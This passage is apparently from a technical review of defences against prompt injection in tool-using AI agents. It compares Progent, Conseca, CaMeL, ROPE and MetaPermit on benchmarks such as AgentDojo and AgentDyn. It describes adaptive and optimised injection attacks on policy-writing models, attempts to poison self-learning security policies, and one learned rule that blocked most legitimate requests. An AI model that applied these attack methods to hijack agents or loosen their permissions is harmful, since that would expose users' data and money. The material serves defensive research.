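Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent's update step. In the first two, they wrote text by hand asking the updating model either to permit every tool or to grant only the permissions the attack needed. In the third, they used AgentVigil, an automated system that searches for injections that work.

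The test automatically approved every expansion, to simulate a user who always makes the risky choice. The guarantee about unapproved expansions therefore never applied, and the test measures only how well the models resist the attack.

Shi and colleagues report that the attacks raised the success rate only "marginally". They give the results as a chart, which Narisetty and colleagues read as showing success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, compared with 1.0% for the standard attack under the same approval setting. If that reading is right, the worst case is about 25 successful attacks instead of 6, out of the 589 cases that Shi and colleagues kept. Knowing about the update step may therefore have helped the attacker a good deal, although the rise is small in percentage points.

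The result is still encouraging for a system that approves everything. However, an attack counted as a success only if the updating model added the permission and the agent then made the harmful call. If the updating model added the permission but the agent ignored the injection, the run counted as a failed attack. The attack success rate therefore doesn't show how often an attacker got a bad rule into the policy, which is the more important number for a test of the policy generator.

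The test leaves out several other attacks:

- **The first policy.** The attacker had no way to influence the request or the policy written from it.
- **Harmful narrowings.** Neither hand-written attack tried to get a loose rule restricted to the wrong recipient, a change that Progent applies without approval.
- **Weaker policy generators.** GPT-4o wrote the policies. With other models in that role, attack success under the standard attack stayed below 5% but was higher than the best model's 1%. A weaker model might also be easier to manipulate through an update.

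Automatic approval covers the worst a careless user could do, because an attacker gains nothing by deceiving an approver who already approves everything.

### The LaunchSafe rerun

Narisetty and colleagues independently reran this kind of test in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy generator. Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. It comes from LaunchSafe, a company that would benefit from a good result for Progent because its own security tools also enforce rules outside the model.

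The evaluation paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal. It left out the travel environment because the model got stuck in extremely long runs. Progent could update its policies, including by adding permissions. The adapted attack was a single hand-written text that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised part of the task, so that the model updating the policies would permit it.

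The table gives averages over three runs. Utility here means the share of user tasks completed while under attack.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adapted attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent, standard attack | Utility, Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
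| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adapted attack did even worse on average, even though it was designed to beat Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording meant for the updating model also made the agent less likely to act on it. They acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Running the adapted attack on an undefended agent would have helped to settle this, but they tested the undefended agent only against the standard attack.

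In banking, the success rate rose from 1.9% with the standard attack to 3.7% with the adapted one. This difference of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), though the paper dismisses it as within one standard deviation. Still, it amounts to only about 8 successes instead of 4 in 216 attempts, which is too few to show much either way.

The workspace results can't show whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The authors checked that a faulty set-up wasn't the cause. In the run they describe, the planted instruction reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question about her appointments. The model could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so inability doesn't explain all the failures. The authors attribute them to a small model's tendency to keep to reading and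 summarising when that is its task, whereas the banking and Slack tasks already require it to take actions.

Excluding the workspace zeros would raise the average attack success rates to about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack and 4% with Progent under the adapted attack. The ranking would not change. The standard deviations across the three runs were small, but every run used the same tasks, so they are little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks.

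With Progent, the agent completed less than half as many Slack tasks and about half as many workspace tasks. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A model this small probably writes poor policies that block necessary steps. A policy that blocks much of the user's work will also block many attacks by accident, so the security result is harder to interpret.

### Optimised attacks and newer models

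*AutoDojo* reports the largest test of optimised attacks so far, covering 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. The attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and sees only how often a planted text succeeds. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve the text over six rounds against the whole defended system, including any model that updates the policy.

| Agent | No defence, optimised | Progent, fixed | Progent, optimised | DRIFT, fixed | DRIFT, optimised |
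|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Progent held up fairly well. Optimisation raised attack success for three of the five agents, but never by more than about two points, and Progent stopped roughly 70% to 90% of the optimised attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With DRIFT, the attack success rate started low but at least doubled for every agent. *AutoDojo* attributes this to DRIFT's filter, which gives the attacker another model to fool.

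Progent's updating model also reads tool results, so one would expect it to be similarly vulnerable. Results on user tasks that leave the choice of action to outside text, such as following the instructions in a landlord's notice, hint at this. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, the optimised attack beat Progent in 5 of 24 such cases, compared with 1 of 24 for the fixed attack. When the request specified everything, the optimised attack succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The numbers are small and the other agents don't show the same jump, but these are the tasks where the policy most needs to expand in response to what the agent reads.

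The same attack on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks shows that a policy can block what the user wants and still let attacks through. In the set of everyday errands, a GPT-4o-mini agent under Progent completed 1 of 20 user tasks when it wasn't under attack. Under optimised attack, it carried out the attacker's goal in 28.5% of cases. That is well below the 90.5% without a defence, but the policies evidently permitted a lot that the users didn't need.

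These figures probably understate what a capable attacker could do. To save money, the researchers optimised the attacks with GPT-OSS-120B writing the policies, then measured their success with GPT-4o writing them. They also required each final attack to be newly written, but a real attacker could reuse an old one if it worked better. The test doesn't show how well a current policy generator would resist manipulation, because GPT-4o is not a recent model, although some of the agents are.

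*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, although it tests a different system, CoDA, whose agents run on diffusion language models. When the researchers supplied the correct policies, an attacker who refined the attack text over many attempts never succeeded. When a language model chose the policies, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and none in the other three environments. Attacks with fixed text succeeded less often in banking. The weak point was therefore the choice of policy, but the attacker did not necessarily manipulate the model that made it, because refining an attack also helps to find gaps in a policy that was too loose from the start.

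*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands, and found no measurable improvement in security across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation, and free-form commands are much harder to describe in rules than a payment with a recipient and an amount. Still, the result suggests that Progent's AgentDojo results may not carry over to coding agents.

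No one seems to have tested Progent yet against a strong attacker who both knows the defence and refines the attack against it. Shi and colleagues and LaunchSafe wrote attacks by hand for Progent but didn't refine them through repeated attempts. AgentVigil and *AutoDojo* refined their attacks but weren't designed for Progent in particular. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy, optimises against it and may also try to deceive the person who approves changes. It would be useful to also count how often a bad rule enters the policy, whether or not the agent then uses it.

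### Policies learned from past attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a system, SED, that examines what an agent did, writes a security rule if it finds harm, and reuses the rule in later tasks. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tried five ways of corrupting this process directly, such as planting false evidence of harm, and all five failed. But after one real attack, in which the agent added an outsider to a private channel, SED learned such a broad rule that the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate membership and invitation requests, down from all 50. The rule still blocked the original attack. Three newer models resisted the initial injection, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

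## Wrong policies without an attacker, and how they are caught

A policy generator that has read nothing malicious can still misjudge the task. Write A* for the ideal allowed set, the calls that the user would want for this task (labelled `W` earlier). A policy P can differ from it in two ways:

```
excess permission  = A(P) − A*    permitted, but the task doesn't need it
missing permission = A* − A(P)    needed for the task, but blocked
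```

### The March invoice

Suppose a user at a firm with 40 email addresses asks her agent to send the March invoice to her colleague Dana. The invoice is in a folder of 60 files. Ignoring the email's subject and body, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 combinations of file and recipient, and she wants one of them.

| What the policy permits | Combinations permitted | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
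| The March invoice to anyone at the firm | 40 | 39 | 0 |
| Any file in the folder to Dana | 60 | 59 | 0 |
| Any file in the folder to anyone at the firm | 2,400 | 2,399 | 0 |
| `invoice_march.pdf` to Dana, when the file is really called `INV-2026-03.pdf` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A generator that lacks a fact can leave a tool argument open or guess its value. Leaving it open allows more than the task needs, while a wrong guess blocks an action the task requires. Conseca's prototype gives its generator the file names, so it could find the right one. Progent's generator sees only the request and the list of tools, so it has to leave the argument open or risk a wrong guess.

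A wrong guess can also produce both errors at once. If `invoice_march.pdf` exists but is last year's invoice, the policy blocks the right file and permits the wrong one. If the refusal names the permitted file, the agent might then send that file.

The number of excess calls is a poor measure of harm. Letting 39 colleagues receive an invoice is probably a minor problem, while one needless permission to change the firm's bank details could be a disaster. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) weights each needless permission by risk, so one in the most dangerous tier counts three times as much as one in the third.

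Missing permissions are much easier to notice than excess ones, because the agent stops and the user complains. Excess permissions usually have no visible effect until something goes wrong. A developer who adjusts the generator in response to complaints will therefore tend to make its policies looser.

The generator can also choose the right rule but encode it incorrectly, as in Conseca's pattern for `work.com`, which lacks a closing `$`. A pattern for a single person's address can have the same problem. With the same kind of search, `dana@firm\.com` also accepts `jordana@firm.com` and `dana@firm.com.evil.org`, so the pattern needs a `^` at the start and a `$` at the end. Progent's language also allows a simpler exact comparison, `recipient == "dana@firm.com"`, but the generator has to choose it.

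### Tasks with more than one right answer

The definitions above assume that each task has a single ideal set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each of their permissions unlocks. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant unlocks only part of what it unlocks. Of the tasks built from Microsoft's tables, 30% to 33% had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. The figure for tasks built from Google's resources was 3.2%.

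In one example, an agent needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One permission covers 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. A user who fears damage should choose the read-only permission, and one who fears leaks might prefer the narrower one.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't measure how often a working agent would have the problem. The problem should also be rarer with Conseca or Progent, because their rules can restrict individual arguments and don't have to accept a vendor's bundle of permissions. But two tools can often do the same job. The agent could attach the invoice to an email or share a link to it, and a policy needs to permit only one of these, so a policy that permits the link isn't wrong just because a reviewer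 expected the attachment.

### How often generators get it wrong

The usual benchmarks measure excess and missing permissions only indirectly. They reveal an excess permission only if the attacker's chosen call uses it, and a missing one only if the agent fails a task because it needed the blocked call and couldn't find another way.

Progent's results on ASB are fairly direct evidence about excess permission, because Shi and colleagues used no hand-written rules there. The 3.9% of attacks that still succeeded mostly relied on tools that resembled useful ones.

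Those failures seem to come more from missing information than from poor reasoning, so a better model might not remove them. Utility stayed close to that of the undefended agent, so the policies rarely left out a necessary tool. Including every necessary tool is much easier on ASB, which has about three tools per task, than in a real office.

On AgentDojo, Progent worked with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried, but the choice of model still matters. The best model's 1% attack success rate means about 6 successful attacks, while a rate just below 5% would mean up to 29. The approver accepted every policy expansion in these runs, so the figures combine mistakes in the first policy and in later updates.

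Missing permission is the bigger problem on AgentDyn, whose tasks average 33 tools and 7 steps. The percentages that Li and colleagues report for its 60 user tasks correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 4 | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 15 | 20.6% | 1.6% |
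| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 8 | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 2 | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page that asks the agent to log in first. A purchase may then require a code sent by email, although nothing in the user's request suggests the agent will need the inbox. Li and colleagues say that Progent's errors in assigning permissions accumulate during a long task until the policy blocks almost every useful tool.

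*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. Its AgentDyn run used the released adapter for Progent, which leaves policy updates off by default. If Li and colleagues used the same setting, errors could not have accumulated across updates. Instead, the first policy would have left out tools that the agent turned out to need. The table would then reflect the harm done by keeping the first policy throughout, and Progent might do considerably better with updates on.

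### Reference policies against model-written ones

The study of CoDA, *Only What You've Signed up For*, provides the best evidence about recent policy writers. Three 2026 models each wrote one policy per AgentDojo task from the request and the tool list. The researchers also prepared a reference policy for each task, which they call an oracle policy. These are the results for the banking environment with DiffusionGemma as the agent:

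| Policy writer | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, refined attacks | Utility under refined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 7.5% | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Reference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 52.1% |

The last four rows use the same agent, enforcement and attack method, so the gap between them comes from the quality of the policies. The reference policies stopped every attack, so the attacks that succeeded against the other policies must have worked because those policies allowed too much. Nobody attacked the policy writers, which never received an injection or a tool result.

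The fixed attacks exposed little of this excess permission. A policy can score about 1% on a standard benchmark and still permit the attacker's goal in roughly one case in ten.

But the reference policies also lowered utility, so they were stricter rather than simply better, probably because of how CoDA restricts arguments. The policy writer decides which tools to permit and whether to restrict their arguments, and code then takes the permitted values from the request. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number is only in the file, the code finds no value and the restriction has no effect. The policy can then permit payments to any account or forbid all payments. The reference policies probably forbade payments more often, which would make them safer but block some legitimate payments.

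The reference policies also had an advantage that a deployed generator wouldn't have. The researchers started each one from a model's draft and revised it over several rounds, using human checks and, in some cases, results from tests during development. The policy-writing models had one attempt and an untuned prompt. So the gap shows the combined value of human judgement, revision and testing.

The problem occurred mostly in banking, but with a different agent, LLaDA-2 Mini, two of the three policy writers also had a 3.7% attack success rate in the Slack environment, which looks like one case in 27.

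### Other tests of models that write permissions

Models do well when the task and the possible permissions are clearly defined. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a model's choices agreed closely with human labels on 60 sampled records, with a kappa of 0.917 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). After reviewers settled the disagreements and set aside two ambiguous cases, the only remaining error was missing permission, at 4.4%. But removing ambiguous cases makes the test easier, because a real generator is most likely to go wrong on them.

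Extracting rules from long documents is much harder. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) asked models to find the security requirements in the design documents of two company applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human resources application and 19.4% of those for a security operations application. These models are old, and the rules governed whole applications rather than single tasks.

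Newer models also seem to have trouble with vague requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial over-privilege. The models made more errors when requests were incomplete or the task was poorly defined.

Even choosing from a list isn't entirely reliable. Xu offered six frontier models both minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but for 22.1% of their choices, another option was at least as good on all four risk measures, which included the number of services the grant reached.

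### When one model is both generator and agent

The enforcer catches a mistake only if the generator and the agent disagree. When one model does both jobs, as GPT-4o did in most of Progent's tests, it could make the same mistakes in both, which would weaken the protection considerably.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email the "March invoice", meaning the one for work done in March, which the firm issued in April. If the generator takes this to mean the invoice dated March, it writes a precise rule that allows the wrong file. If the agent makes the same mistake, the enforcer lets it send that file. If the generator had read the request differently from the agent, the enforcer would have blocked the email, and the user would probably have noticed.

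Let `a` be the share of tasks in which the agent proposes a particular kind of wrong call, and `g` the share in which the policy permits it. If the two errors are independent, the call gets through in `a × g` of tasks. If both shares are 10%, that is 1% of tasks. If the two errors always occur in the same tasks, the call gets through in 10% of tasks, and the policy blocks none of the wrong calls.

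No one seems to have measured where real systems fall between these extremes, though some of Shi and colleagues' experiments come close. With GPT-4o writing the policies, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% (a 97% reduction) when GPT-4o was also the agent, and from 6.8% to 0.5% (a 93% reduction) when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4. Using the same model for both roles therefore wasn't obviously worse. But the two agents differed greatly in how often they fell for attacks without the policies, and attack success is weak evidence about misreadings that involve no attacker.

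In the CoDA tests, policy-writing models from three companies failed at similar rates in banking. They may have made the same mistakes, or the policy format may have left them no better choice. The published rates don't show whether they failed on the same tasks. A proper test would have several models write policies for the same tasks, use each model as the agent too, and record every wrong call that the agent proposes and the policy permits.

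A second policy generator would be affordable for many tasks. In the CoDA study, writing a policy took 5 to 9 seconds on average and cost about 1 to 4 cents. A developer could permit only the calls that both policies permit, which would reduce excess permission but block more useful work, or have the system ask the user about differences between the policies. Neither approach helps when both models make the same mistake.

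### Checks by people

Conseca's written reasons can expose a rule that doesn't do what it was meant to do, as with the `work.com` pattern. But the same model writes the reason and the rule, so a misunderstanding of the task will usually appear in both. For example, "Colleagues may need the invoice" is a bad reason, even though it is consistent with the whole-firm rule.

Tsai and Bagdasarian also suggest logging the policies so that the user, the developer or a trusted third party can audit them later. An audit can reveal that the generator keeps making the same error, though it can't undo an email the agent has already sent. The reviewer also has more time to check a policy than a user who is waiting for her agent.

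In Conseca, the developer can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts. The user is the best person to catch a policy that doesn't match what she meant, because she knows which invoice she had in mind and that it is for Dana. She is unlikely to notice a missing `$` or to predict that the agent will need a tool she has never heard of.

Reviewers may also notice a bad rule more easily than a missing one. Kholkar and Ahuja report that security engineers reviewed the generated policies for both applications and deployed them after minimal changes. Yet the best model had found only about half of one application's rules and a fifth of the other's. The scoring may have been too strict, or the engineers may have corrected the rules they were given without checking for missing ones, but the paper doesn't establish which.

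How the system presents a policy probably matters a lot. "Can send any file in this folder to 40 people" is easier to judge than a regular expression. When there are several minimal grants, Xu recommends showing the approver the alternatives so that she can choose, for example, between a link and an attachment.

Example policies, like the set in Conseca's prompt, help the generator avoid mistakes in the first place. A good set can show the right format and how strict to be, but examples may also spread errors. If they use patterns without a `$`, the generator will probably copy them. Tsai and Bagdasarian didn't test the generator without the examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples help.

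A developer can also keep some examples with known correct policies out of the prompt and use them to test the generator. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which controls agents' tool use with a fixed set of logical rules, recommends several tests that would also suit generated policies. One is to have other people write some of the scenarios, so that the tests don't all share the developer's assumptions. Another is mutation testing, in which someone damages a rule, for example by removing the `$`, and checks whether the tests fail. These methods can find errors in the cases they cover but can't show that the generator's next policy will be correct.

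### Checks by software

The simplest software check is whether a policy is well formed. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to turn written instructions into rules in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. Ordinary code then checks the syntax, confirms that the rules refer to things that exist, and looks for contradictions that make a policy impossible to satisfy. In the invoice example, these checks could catch a misspelt argument name or a rule requiring an amount both below 50 and above 100. The whole-firm rule would pass because it is well formed.

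Code can also look for overlaps between rules. Suppose a Progent policy has one rule allowing email to Dana and another allowing email to anyone at Dana's firm. The first rule is redundant, which suggests that email was supposed to be limited to Dana and the second rule removed that limit by accident. If the second rule instead forbids all email to the firm, the rule for Dana has no effect because `forbid` takes priority. An SMT solver like the one Progent uses for updates can find both problems, but it can't determine which rule the user would want to keep.

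The Cedar system adds a second check, in which a model judges whether the policy matches the original instructions. This could catch the whole-firm rule, but the check relies on another model, which may miss the same errors as the one that wrote the policy.

Formal verification goes further by proving facts about every call a policy permits. *RAISE* (2026) checks each generated Cedar policy against a verification plan, which states the access that the policy must grant and the most it may grant. In the notation used here, if `L` is the set of calls it must permit and `U` the largest set it may permit, the solver tests whether:

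```
L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U
```

Each half of the check catches one kind of error. If `L` contains the email sending `INV-2026-03.pdf` to Dana, the policy with the wrong file name fails the first half. If `U` contains only email to Dana, the rule that allows email to the whole firm fails the second. Cedar's tools can also produce a counterexample, such as a permitted email to Bob, which a user can judge without reading the rule.

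A limitation of verification is that someone has to write `L` and `U`. If `U` permits email to anyone at the firm, the whole-firm rule passes, and the proof is correct but doesn't help. If `L` and `U` both equalled A*, the generator would be unnecessary. Verification is therefore most useful when the exact policy is hard to state but rough bounds, such as "never outside the firm", are easy.

A model can also write the plan, but then the plan can be wrong. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system that uses feedback from a solver to improve a model's policies, uses cases with independent reference policies to test whether passing a model-written plan predicts that a policy is correct. Independent references are the right comparison because a generator and a verifier that share a misunderstanding will agree with each other.

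### Standing policies

Progent also lets people write rules that apply to every task, such as a company's rules on data or a developer's limits on sensitive tools. Shi and colleagues call these generic policies, and the enforcer always consults them first:

| Standing policy | Generated policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the call | Not consulted | Runs |
| Forbids the call | Not consulted | Blocked |
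| Has no matching rule | Allows the call | Runs |
| Has no matching rule | Forbids the call or has no matching rule | Blocked |

This is a strong check on errors that a person can foresee. If the firm never sends invoices to outsiders by email, it can add:

```
forbid send_email when { not (recipient match "@firm\.com$") }
```

The enforcer then blocks `dana@firm.com.evil.org` even if the generated pattern accepts it. It still allows email to the 39 other colleagues, because the standing rule isn't specific to this task. Standing policies also can't add missing permissions that nobody anticipated.

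Shi and colleagues claim more than this. Write `G` for the standing policy and `A(G, P)` for the calls that run when the enforcer applies `G` and then the generated policy `P`. They state that:

```
A(G, P) ⊆ A(G)
```

This would mean that a generated policy can never permit anything beyond what the standing policy permits. The claim is false under their definition of `A`. Suppose `G` contains only the rule above, which is not an `allow` rule. A policy blocks whatever it doesn't explicitly allow, so `A(G)` is empty. If `P` allows email to Dana, her invoice goes through, because no rule in `G` matches the call and the decision passes to `P`. So `A(G, P)` contains a call that `A(G)` doesn't.

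The procedure actually gives the following result, where `F(G)` is the set of calls that `G` explicitly forbids:

```
A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) − F(G))
```

A generated policy therefore can't permit anything the standing policy forbids. This is the more useful property and probably what Shi and colleagues meant. Their claim would be true if the right-hand side were the set of calls that `G` doesn't forbid.

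Under the formula, a generated policy also can't take away anything the standing policy allows. If a developer allows `read_file` for every task, a generated rule limiting it to the invoice folder has no effect, and the agent can still read the payroll. The same applies to the read-only tools that Shi and colleagues always allowed on AgentDojo. Always allowing a tool means fewer tasks lack a permission they need, but any excess permission applies to every task.

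A similar problem arises when several people write standing policies, which Progent ranks by priority. If the company's policy ranks first and allows reading the whole shared drive, an employee can't use a lower-ranked policy to protect her own folder. Shi and colleagues say that lower-ranked policies can further restrict the remaining calls, but those are only the calls that no higher-ranked policy covers.

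The published algorithm treats a call as undecided by the standing rules if the result is the default refusal message. If a developer gave a `forbid` rule that same message, the algorithm as printed would treat calls matching that rule as undecided, and the generated policy could then allow them. The real software may well avoid this, for example by recording separately whether a rule matched.

To make Shi and colleagues' claim hold literally, a developer could require both policies to allow each call, which gives `A(G) ∩ A(P)`. Someone would then have to list in advance everything that any task might need, and a forgotten tool would be unavailable even if the user clearly asked for it.

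## Other places to put the isolated model

Conseca and Progent isolate the model that writes the permissions. Other designs isolate the model that makes a different decision, such as which steps the agent takes or which data it can see. The designs are easiest to compare by which decision each one assigns to a model that hasn't read the attacker's text.

### Isolating the planner

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary code sits between them and gives the privileged model labels in place of the text. "Summarise my unread email" then works as follows:

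1. The privileged model tells the code to fetch the unread email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. It asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The code passes the emails to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the code to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The stranger's instruction to forward the inbox reaches only a model that can't send anything. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, as it can under Conseca.

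The drawback is that the planner isn't given the text stored in `$VAR1`, so if that text is an email saying that a meeting has moved, the planner can't decide to update the calendar. Willison himself thought the pattern was a poor solution because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) uses an isolated model to decide what the agent may know. Suppose an agent books a doctor's appointment by chatting with the clinic's system, which asks about the user's finances and invents a reason for needing the answer. Before the conversation starts, one model reads the task and the user's stored data and passes on only what the task needs. A second model holds the conversation, and it can't reveal the user's bank balance because it never received it. In tests with an agent built on Gemini Ultra, a single manipulative message cut the agent's protection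 of private data from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent achieved 97%.

This limits what a hijacked agent can reveal, but not which tools it calls. It also assumes the stored data contains nothing hostile. An inbox wouldn't qualify, since the isolated model would have to read strangers' emails to pick out the relevant ones.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the document goes to the attacker, even though the planner chose the right steps.

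Their system, CaMeL, therefore checks where values come from. An isolated model reads the request and writes the whole plan as a program, which looks roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=read_file("plan.pdf"))
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies that people wrote in advance. One policy might require that anyone who receives a file already has access to it. The attacker has no access to `plan.pdf`, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

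CaMeL tracks where each argument came from, which the enforcers in Conseca and Progent don't do. No model writes CaMeL's policies, so a model's mistake can't loosen them. The model that reads outside text doesn't choose any tool calls, so it can't search for harmful calls that the policy permits.

The tradeoff is that the program has to cover the whole task in advance, and someone has to write policies for the tools before anyone uses the system. With Conseca, the agent can change its approach after reading an email, and developers can add Conseca to an existing agent.

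Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report in *MetaPermit* that CaMeL's published utility on AgentDojo is 77%, with almost no successful attacks and a token overhead of 2.8 times. They also compared CaMeL with their own system. With Qwen3-235B as the model, CaMeL completed 51% to 74% of tasks under attack in the four AgentDojo environments, close to the undefended agent's 54% to 71%. It completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

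With another model, MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL did much worse on AgentDojo, completing 13% to 56% of tasks. In most of the failed runs that blocked the attack, the program made at most two tool calls. The model typically wrote code to fetch the information but not to act on it. The low scores therefore partly measure how well MiniMax-M2.7 writes CaMeL programs.

### Isolating the choice of sources

*ROPE* also checks where values come from, but it keeps an ordinary agent that can read outside text and change its plans. Before the task starts, an isolated model reads the request, trusted facts about the user's account and a fixed list of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. For each argument, it chooses which sources may supply the value. It can accept only the user's request, or it can also accept a sender the user named or the user's own records, such as past transactions. Code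 then checks that the value in each sensitive call appears in an accepted source.

If the user asks for the tasks in Alice's email, the isolated model can name Alice as a source. The agent may then use an address from any message the mail system has authenticated as hers, even if nobody knew that address at the start. This needs no policy update or approval. An address from a stranger's email stays blocked, however persuasive the email is. But if Alice forwards a client's message, the client's text may count as hers.

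On AgentDyn without attacks, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Attacks succeeded against ROPE 0.3% of the time. ROPE did very well on tasks where other defences do badly, but three of its five authors also helped to build AgentDyn, so an independent test would be valuable.

### MetaPermit

In MetaPermit, a model describes each tool call the agent proposes by choosing values for five fixed attributes. Code then applies the same short list of hand-written rules to every description, so there is no policy for the individual task.

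In Ma and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. The transaction history contains a note from Eve, an attacker, telling the agent to send the money to her. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should describe the call like this:

| Attribute | Question | Possible values | Payment to Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action? | true, false | true |
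| `intent_clarity` | Is her goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear |
| `intent_risk` | Could it do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low | high |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve her goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does her request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned | misaligned |

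The rules block any call with misaligned arguments. The payment to Bob differs only in the last row, and the rules allow it. The rules also block high-risk calls when the request is ambiguous or the tool isn't essential. The attributes have 96 possible combinations, 8 of which permit the call, so a person can review the complete rule set.

In the system Ma and colleagues tested, a single model call fills in all five attributes, and it also receives the results of earlier tool calls. Only the wording of the prompt keeps the first two attributes apart from the attacker's text. Ma and colleagues state that outside text can't influence these two, because they depend only on the user's request. That would be true if a separate model call filled them in.

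By the standard used for the other designs, the tested version of MetaPermit doesn't isolate any decision. A developer could isolate the first two attributes, since the framework allows a separate classifier for each. But each has the same value for Bob and Eve, so isolating them wouldn't prevent the theft.

### How well MetaPermit works

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using five fixed attack texts. The table gives tasks completed under attack, and the last column shows the range across AgentDyn's three environments.

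| Agent | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, overall | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 26.5% | 62.4% | 45–69% |
| Qwen3-235B | CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% | 9–19% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 2.9% | 62.8% | 31–55% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | CaMeL | 0.3% | 25.8% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.1% | 53.9% | 17–36% |

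The 0.1% in the last row is six cases. In all six, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's written reasoning, where the model was rejecting it, and no harmful call ran.

MetaPermit reduced utility much more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, a difference that isn't visible in the overall figures. On AgentDojo, the MiniMax agent completed 69.4% of tasks with MetaPermit and 72.0% without it. On AgentDyn, both agents lost much of their utility. Ma and colleagues derived the attributes from patterns in AgentDojo's tasks, so the AgentDyn results are probably a better indication of how MetaPermit would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

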